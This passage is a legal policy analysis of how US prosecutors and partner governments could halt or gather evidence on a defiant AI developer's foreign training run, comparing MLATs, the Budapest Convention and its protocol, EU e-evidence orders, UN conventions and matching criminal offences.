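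The Budapest Convention offers a quicker way to preserve evidence. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd member in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Each member must keep a contact point open around the clock, and the convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, not just hacking. If the partner country were a member, American officials could ask its contact point to have the data centre's logs preserved. The logs would then be kept for at least 60 days while prosecutors prepared a formal request.

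Preservation matters because evidence can disappear when requests are slow. In the survey, 41% of EU respondents had found that data held abroad no longer existed by the time they asked for it.

The convention's Second Additional Protocol would go further by providing a procedure for emergencies, defined as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. Costa Rica will accept emergency requests directly at its 24-hour contact point, with a copy to its central authority, according to Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, a Dutch government record. American prosecutors would need evidence that the model poses an imminent danger, not just a forecast.

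The protocol is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists four, although 52 countries, including the United States, have signed. Europol and Eurojust had expected it to take effect in August 2026. It can take effect no sooner than three months after a fifth country ratifies. If the fifth ratification came on 5 December 2026, the protocol would take effect on 1 April 2027, after the run in the example had finished.

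Outside emergencies, one of the protocol's procedures gives a government 45 days to serve an order on a local service provider, and the provider up to 45 more to produce traffic data, which show who exchanged messages and when. The two steps could take 90 of the 100 days.

The European Union has a faster system for its members, except Denmark. Since 18 August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one participating country has been able to send an order for electronic evidence directly to a service provider's office or representative in another. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, as Emerging Europe's *The EU's E-Evidence framework* (2026) explains. A separate order requires the provider to preserve data.

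The new system may start slowly. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 countries that had not reported full adoption of the accompanying directive. In the survey, conducted in 2025, only 19% of EU judicial respondents said they were very familiar with the new EU rules and the Second Additional Protocol, and 10% had never heard of them.

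American prosecutors can't issue these European orders. German prosecutors could use one to get logs from a cloud provider in Ireland, but only in a criminal case. If Germany punished defiance of a stop order with an administrative fine, the regulator would have to use a slower method.

The United States has made its own agreements for direct requests under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law on access to data held by technology companies. Agreements with Britain and Australia came into force in 2022 and 2024. They let investigators in one country send an order for data in a serious criminal case straight to a provider in the other, without waiting for that country's central authority. The United States still had no such agreement with the EU in August 2026, when the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's E-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today. Now Comes the Hard Work* called for one.

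If the data centre were in Britain, American prosecutors might be able to demand its records under the agreement. But the agreement is aimed at companies that provide communication, storage or computing services to the public, and at companies that handle data for those providers. The subsidiary could argue that it does neither, because it only trains a model for its parent. An independent cloud company would have a much weaker argument.

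Investigators can also ask a company to hand over data voluntarily, which has become routine for email and social media. In a sample of eight companies, Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests from EU authorities in 2024, including 28,608 emergency requests. Of all requests, 76% succeeded. In the example, however, the company that holds the data is also a suspect.

With these methods, the agency could learn within days, and sometimes hours, whether the chips were still running. But none of them lets a prosecutor order the subsidiary to switch the chips off. The subsidiary could answer a European order for its logs in eight hours and continue the training run during that time.

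### When governments act within hours

Governments can act much faster than these averages when they consider a case important enough. The Council of the European Union reports that the United States has helped European investigators obtain evidence in under 24 hours in exceptionally serious emergencies. After the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris in January 2015, Microsoft says it took 45 minutes to give the FBI emails that French investigators wanted. If a partner country believed that a model could cause mass deaths, its ministers would surely not leave the American request waiting for ten months.

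The legal basis for this fast help is a rule that lets American companies disclose data voluntarily in an emergency. Investigators don't have to show probable cause, so they can avoid the slowest part of an ordinary request. But the rule only permits a willing company to hand over information, so it would not help against a company that refused to stop a training run.

The partner country could force a halt within hours only if its own law gave it the power to do so. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic worked that quickly because it relied on an American statute and went to an American company. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It did not need a treaty because the company was already under Dutch law.

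The partner country might be able to act under a similar law of its own on national security, electricity supply or dangerous activities. Its police could also open their own case and seize the chips if the conduct was a crime there. American officials could send the evidence for either step the same day through police or intelligence channels, and a formal request might follow later or not at all. If no local law covered the situation, even a government determined to act might have to wait for its legislature to pass one.

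A country that acts quickly may also lift its order within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its Nexperia order after seven weeks, and the American restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. If the partner country stopped the training run at once but allowed it to resume after seven weeks, the developer would finish the model on about day 150 instead of day 100.

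## What changes when defying a stop order becomes a crime

Congress could remove the first obstacle to a treaty request by making it a crime to defy a stop order. American prosecutors would then have a criminal matter to cite even if the developer had defied the agency openly, without lying, deleting logs or exporting anything without a licence. The help they could get would still depend on the wording of the offence, which legislators usually choose with domestic trials in mind.

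### A British model

Britain already has an offence of this kind in another field. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets the government intervene when the acquisition of a company or sensitive asset could harm national security. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

A minister makes the order without going to court. Under section 33 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, anyone who fails to comply with it "without reasonable excuse" commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both. After a conviction, the court can also order the offender to comply by a certain date. But a trial would take far too long for that order to affect a training run with 100 days left.

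Several other parts of the act would suit an AI law:

- Company officers are guilty too if the offence results from their consent, connivance or neglect (section 36).
- The minister can impose a fine instead, if satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed the offence (section 40).
- The minister can ask a court for an injunction, even against a person outside the United Kingdom (section 48).
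- The offence covers conduct abroad, whatever the offender's nationality (section 52).

In its 2022 commentary *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the law firm Kingsley Napley expected prosecutions to be exceptionally rare. Rare prosecutions would not necessarily weaken a treaty request, which requires a genuine criminal investigation but no record of convictions.

Section 43, however, prevents the government from both fining and prosecuting a person for the same offence. If an AI agency worked under the same rule and fined the developer in the first week, it could no longer prosecute and would lose its basis for asking another country for help. The agency should therefore hold back the fine, or the legislature could make each day of training a separate offence.

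### The maximum sentence

Two UN conventions, on organised crime and on cybercrime, oblige countries to help each other with any "serious crime", subject to other conditions. Both define this as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, regardless of the sentence a judge would impose.

| Offence | Maximum prison sentence | Serious crime under the UN definition |
|---|---|---|
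| Breaching an order under the British act | 5 years | Yes |
| Giving the minister false information under the British act | 2 years | No |
| Contempt of court in England | 2 years | No |
| Disobeying a lawful order under Canada's Criminal Code | 2 years | No |
| Making a false statement to a US agency | 5 years, in most cases | Yes |
| Wilfully breaking US export controls | 20 years | Yes |
| Defying a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act | None | No |

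A country that set a maximum sentence of two years for defying an AI regulator would therefore lose access to both conventions. A maximum far above four years would not widen that access. The conventions do not specify which country's maximum counts. The natural reading is that the requesting state's does, since that state is investigating the offence, but a developer's lawyers could argue otherwise if the partner country's maximum were only two years. Governments drafting matching offences could avoid this argument by all setting a five-year maximum.

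### Intent, companies and conduct abroad

British prosecutors can win a conviction under section 33 without proving that the defendant meant to break the law, whereas the American export offence requires wilfulness. The lower standard makes convictions easier at home but may complicate a request for legal assistance, because the partner country's nearest offence might cover only deliberate disobedience. Prosecutors can still allege deliberate conduct in the request. The difference between the two laws hardly matters if they attach proof that the agency delivered the order to the subsidiary's managers, and an email in which the managers discuss ignoring it.

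The British defence of reasonable excuse would need adapting to allow an operator a few hours to shut down a large cluster safely. Adapting it is harder if the partner country has a blocking statute, because the subsidiary's managers could say that obeying the American order would have been illegal where they live. Congress could declare that foreign law is no excuse, but local engineers would then have to break one country's law or the other's, and their government would have a good reason to refuse assistance.

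Companies pose a different problem because some countries do not convict them of crimes. Germany, for example, imposes administrative fines on them instead. When Vietnam ratified the cybercrime convention, it declared that companies would face criminal liability only as far as its Criminal Code provides, according to Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. If an American request named only the subsidiary, officials in a country that does not convict companies might see no possible offender. If the offence also covers company officers, prosecutors can name them. Liability for neglect is less useful abroad than liability for consent, since fewer countries would jail a director who merely failed to notice that the chips were still running.

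Congress would have to state clearly that the offence applied to conduct abroad, because American courts would otherwise presume that it did not. But a very broad claim of jurisdiction abroad could invite a refusal from a country that may decline to help with acts committed outside the requesting state. Congress could reduce this risk by making it a crime to cause or allow training to continue anywhere in the world after a stop order. An executive in California who told a foreign subsidiary to continue training would then commit the crime in the United States. Congress could keep the clause on conduct abroad so that prosecutors could also charge the subsidiary's managers.

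### Defying an order or training without permission

Legislators could instead make it a crime to train a large model without a licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes international limits that such a law could adopt. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

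Prosecutors could ask for help sooner with a licensing offence, because the crime begins when the unlicensed run does and no agency has to issue an order first. If the crime is instead defying a stop order, an American court that suspended the order would also remove the basis for the request.

A licensing offence is harder to match abroad, because a general offence of disobeying official orders would not cover it. Even a partner country with its own licensing system might have approved the run. The conduct would then be lawful there, and the request would fail the dual criminality test.

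A statute could make it a crime both to train without a licence and to defy a stop order. A developer would need a licence to train above a certain size, and a stop order would suspend it. Anyone who continued would commit both offences, and prosecutors could describe the conduct in whichever way came closer to the partner country's law.

### Whether contempt of court would serve instead

A legislature that did not want to create a new crime could rely on the courts' power to punish contempt. The agency would ask a judge for an injunction against the training run, and a company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt. In the United States, an injunction can also bind people who knowingly act with the company, so it might cover the subsidiary's managers if the court had jurisdiction over them.

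American law distinguishes civil contempt, in which a judge uses fines or jail to make someone obey, from criminal contempt, which punishes disobedience that has already happened. Civil contempt is closer to what the agency wants, but it is a poor basis for an MLAT request because nobody is investigating or prosecuting a crime. In criminal contempt cases, the judge normally asks federal prosecutors to prosecute, and an MLAT request based on their investigation would be much stronger.

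Criminal contempt fits badly with the UN definition of a serious crime. The federal statute sets no maximum prison sentence and leaves the punishment to the court. Prosecutors could argue that an offence with no upper limit has a maximum of more than four years, but a foreign official might not agree. In England the maximum is two years, which is too low.

Dual criminality is another obstacle. A German court can fine a company that disobeys an injunction and detain those responsible for up to two years in total, but these are civil enforcement measures, and the disobedience is not in itself a crime. A German official asked to help with an American contempt case might therefore find no equivalent German offence.

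A foreign judge may be more willing to trust an injunction than an agency's order, since an injunction has been examined by an independent American judge, particularly if the company had a chance to argue against it. Under the British act, breaching the minister's order is already a crime, and the minister can also seek an injunction. For AI, this combination would be better than relying on contempt alone, which would make the agency wait for a hearing.

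### The organised crime convention

Hazim notes that almost every state has joined the United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, adopted in 2000. Its members include the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, which have no general MLAT in force with the United States. Article 18 of the convention supplies a full set of rules for requests between countries without such a treaty. Making defiance of a stop order a crime with a five-year maximum sentence could therefore give American prosecutors a treaty basis they now lack for a request to Abu Dhabi.

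The convention could also help authorities freeze or seize the chips. Under Article 13, a country that receives a proper request must take measures to freeze or seize equipment used in the offence, so that a court can later confiscate it. The convention's definition of seizure includes temporarily taking "custody or control of property", which could cover a data centre. These duties are subject to the requested country's domestic law, and it may refuse for lack of dual criminality or to protect its essential interests. The convention would not give a foreign prosecutor the power to order a halt.

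Its other conditions are stricter than those of an ordinary MLAT. Besides being serious, the crime must be transnational and involve an organised criminal group. The example is easily transnational, because the subsidiary trains the model in one country while executives direct it from another.

A company seems an unlikely organised criminal group, but the definition does not mention violence, secrecy or the other usual marks of a gang. It requires:

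- a structured group of three or more people, which need not have formal roles or a fixed membership;
- existence for a period of time;
- joint action with the aim of committing at least one serious crime;
- a purpose of obtaining a financial or other material benefit, directly or indirectly.

Suppose the parent's chief executive, its head of research and the subsidiary's director agree to continue the run after receiving the order. They are three people in an established structure who would act together for weeks and expect the finished model to earn money. If they know that continuing is a serious crime, agreeing to continue makes committing that crime part of their plan, though their lawyers would say they aimed only to build a product. American prosecutors need only reasonable grounds to suspect that such a group is involved when they send the request.

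The financial purpose could be missing in other cases. Volunteers who trained a model and gave it away might not be seeking any material benefit, even if the model was just as dangerous. The convention would also fit poorly if one executive had deceived everyone else into thinking the agency had lifted the order.

So an AI company could meet the convention's conditions on paper, but it would be harder to persuade an official in the partner country to apply them. The official would have to treat the managers of a major investor as an organised criminal group, under a convention whose stated purpose is to combat transnational organised crime. A nervous ministry could easily decide that the negotiators never meant to cover a dispute between a regulator and a technology firm. Where an ordinary MLAT is available, prosecutors would probably do better to use it.

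### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has the same definition of a serious crime, according to the Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty*, which compares the cybercrime text with older treaties. But under Article 35 of the final text, which the Council of the European Union has published, members must cooperate in collecting and sharing electronic evidence of any serious crime, whether or not the offender belongs to a group or hopes to make money.

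In an AI case, this would cover much of the useful evidence, including training logs, messages between managers and saved versions of the model. Members may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under their own law. But they generally cannot demand this dual criminality before preserving data, unless they have reserved the right to refuse when they expect the later disclosure request to fail for lack of it. As under the Budapest Convention, a member would keep the data for at least 60 days.

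The wider duties to freeze and confiscate property apply only to crimes the convention itself creates, such as hacking and computer fraud. A developer that trains a model on its own machines commits none of these, so the convention would help prosecutors obtain the logs but not the chips. The forms of assistance include "seizing or similarly securing" data. Using that wording to have police lock the model's weights and stop the run would stretch it too far, because investigators can collect the weights as evidence by copying them.

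No country can use the UN Cybercrime Convention yet. It had 96 signatories but only three ratifications by early December 2026, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Britain, Canada, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia have signed but not ratified it, and the United States has not signed.

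The convention takes effect on the 90th day after the 40th ratification (United Nations, 2024). Even if 37 more countries had ratified it on 5 December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 5 March 2027. American prosecutors still could not have relied on it then unless the United States had joined.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A treaty on AI could require its members to create matching offences and help each other enforce them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Under Article VII of the convention, each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. It must also pass criminal laws against these activities and apply them to its own citizens abroad. The same article, as quoted by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, obliges members to cooperate and "afford the appropriate form of legal assistance".

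Copying this for AI would largely solve the dual criminality problem, because every member would have the offence. It would also apply to the engineers in the example more directly than the American bills do. The partner country would have to punish them for training on its territory, and so would their home countries if they came from elsewhere. The duty to punish citizens for what they do abroad does not extend to companies, so it would not by itself oblige the United States to punish the parent company for what happened in the partner country.

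The duty of assistance is worded so loosely that a government could send a few documents and claim to have given an appropriate form of help. Governments may also fail to pass the laws they have agreed to pass. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and by 2003 so many members still lacked the necessary laws that the OPCW adopted a special plan to get them enacted.

If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that calls for a halt to superintelligence development, has published a draft treaty. Article IX would require each member to pass laws penalising restricted research and to help with verification, but it does not mention legal assistance between prosecutors.

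### The example with and without a matching offence

Suppose Congress now makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly cause or allow training to continue after a stop order. The agency orders the parent and the subsidiary to stop, but the subsidiary keeps training. The partner country requires dual criminality for compulsory measures, as many countries do, and its law allows police to seize the tools of a crime.

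| Test | Only the United States has the offence | Both countries have it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal matter | Passed | Passed |
| Dual criminality | Failed for compulsory measures, unless an older local offence fits | Passed, if officials treat the American order like one from their own regulator |
| Available measure | Voluntary interviews and records | Search, production of logs and seizure of the chips, but no order to halt |
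| No ground for refusal | Uncertain: the host can cite security or the fact that the training is on its own soil | Uncertain, but a refusal is harder to justify |
| Enough time | Failed | Failed in a typical case; a seizure on day 75 is possible if all goes smoothly |

If defying the order is a crime only in the United States, the request gets one step further than it would if the law relied on civil penalties. American prosecutors can take voluntary statements about who decided to continue, and in a country such as Canada they could also get the logs. They might use this evidence to convict the parent company's executives. But the chips keep running, and the subsidiary finishes the model on day 100.

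Adding an allegation of fraud or obstruction might let the local police search for evidence, but it would not make the chips tools of the crime.

If both countries make defying a stop order a crime, the partner country can treat the chips as tools of a crime under its own law. Its officials would still have to treat the American order as if their own regulator had issued it, and some might refuse. The two legislatures could settle this in advance by stating that an order from a recognised foreign regulator counts for the purposes of legal assistance.

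The partner country could refuse on the same grounds as before. But a government that had made defying stop orders a crime would find it awkward to argue that enforcing one was contrary to its basic principles. It could still refuse on the ground that this particular model mattered to its security.

If the treaty request went unusually smoothly and took 75 days, the police would seize the chips with 25 days of training left. That would be a success for the treaty, unless the developer had a recent checkpoint and enough chips elsewhere to finish training.

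The partner country's regulator can act much faster by issuing its own order, which does not require the treaty. Suppose the American agency sends its evidence on day 1, the local regulator orders a halt on day 3, and the subsidiary obeys on day 4. The subsidiary's managers have good reason to obey, since they now face prison in the country where they live if they defy the order. If the run was planned to last 165 days in total, it would stop at 42% complete, compared with 85% if the police seized the chips on day 75.

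### Help where it is least needed

Where the treaty worked well, there would usually be a faster way to stop a training run. A country cannot punish people for defying stop orders unless someone has the power to issue them, so a partner country with a matching offence will normally have a regulator that can halt the run. A partner without a matching offence will probably be unable to give compulsory help.

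A government that has the power to halt the run but considers the model too valuable to stop is unlikely to let its police seize the chips for a foreign prosecutor. In some countries, an independent judge or prosecutor might act on the request without ministers' support, but ministers could often refuse it before it reached the judge or prosecutor.

The best exception is a partner country that is willing to act but lacks evidence. Its regulator may have to convince a court that the model is dangerous, while the test results, the internal warnings and the people who wrote them are in California. The partner country would then be the one asking for help, and the United States would be glad to give it. American officials could also send the material unasked, since Article 18 of the organised crime convention permits this for information about criminal matters.

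This works only if the partner country also has a criminal matter. The local police could open an investigation into the subsidiary, and the United States could then consent to the regulator's use of the same evidence. That would let the regulator rely on American test results when defending its order against the subsidiary's appeal. A matching offence helps because it lets each country send evidence to the other, even though neither country's prosecutor orders the halt.

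A country might also ban unlicensed training in its criminal code without giving any agency the power to order the subsidiary to stop a run. Its police could still investigate and seize equipment, and an American request with detailed evidence might prompt them to open a case they would not have opened on their own. The treaty could then help stop the run itself, if the police moved quickly.

The treaty also remains useful after the chips have stopped, because a local order does not identify the executive who told the subsidiary to ignore the agency. American prosecutors would need messages and testimony from the partner country to prove who did, and might need records from there to find out where the developer had sent its checkpoints. To try the subsidiary's director in the United States, they would have to use extradition, which is a separate procedure. A conviction two years later would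 not undo the training, but it might make the next developer's executives less willing to defy an order.

### Whether help would come too late by design

One objection to relying on a crime of defiance is that no crime occurs until someone defies the order. Prosecutors cannot ask another country for help to prevent a breach, and by the time the breach has happened, the model is already more advanced than the agency wanted.

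The objection is correct, but the delay it identifies can be short. If the order gives the subsidiary 24 hours to stop, prosecutors lose one day, while the rest of the procedure would take at least two months even in the smooth example. Prosecutors could shorten the procedure by agreeing on a model request with the partner country before any emergency, with the legal sections already translated.

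Legislators can also make earlier conduct a crime. A statute could require the developer to confirm within 12 hours how it will comply, and make a deliberate failure to answer an offence. It could also forbid the developer to move checkpoints abroad after receiving an order. Under American conspiracy law, executives and managers who agree to ignore the order may commit a crime as soon as one of them takes a step to carry out the plan, such as reserving chips in another country. Prosecutors would need evidence of the agreement, which they are unlikely to have on the first day unless an insider comes forward.

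A licensing offence would avoid most of this problem, since an unlicensed run is criminal from the start. But it would not help with a licensed run that turned out to be dangerous, because the developer would commit no crime unless it continued training after the agency suspended the licence.

### Whether companies would report fewer incidents

A more serious worry is that the threat of prison would make companies less open with the regulator. Regulators often learn of a model's dangerous behavior from its developer. If a report may lead to a stop order, and a mistake in carrying out the order may lead to prison, a company's lawyers will want to review every report before it is sent, and some incidents might go unreported.

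Staff might also answer fewer questions. Under the US Constitution, people can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. An engineer who feared prosecution for continuing the run could refuse to tell the agency whether the chips were still on. If defiance led only to civil penalties, the engineer would have a much weaker basis for refusing.

How much a criminal penalty encourages companies to hide problems depends on what the law punishes. If the crime is defying a stop order, a company that reports a dangerous model and then obeys the order has not committed it. The incentive to hide problems would be stronger if the law also punished developers for creating a dangerous model. The British standard of neglect may be unwise for the same reason. A safety manager who could go to prison for overlooking a cluster that someone else had left running might prefer not to know about it.

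Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict since the 1970s. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, and a pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could likewise bar prosecutors from using a company's incident report against the people who made it, but still let them prosecute anyone who later ignored a stop order. The partner country would need to respect the same limit, or a report protected in the United States could become evidence against the subsidiary's engineers there.
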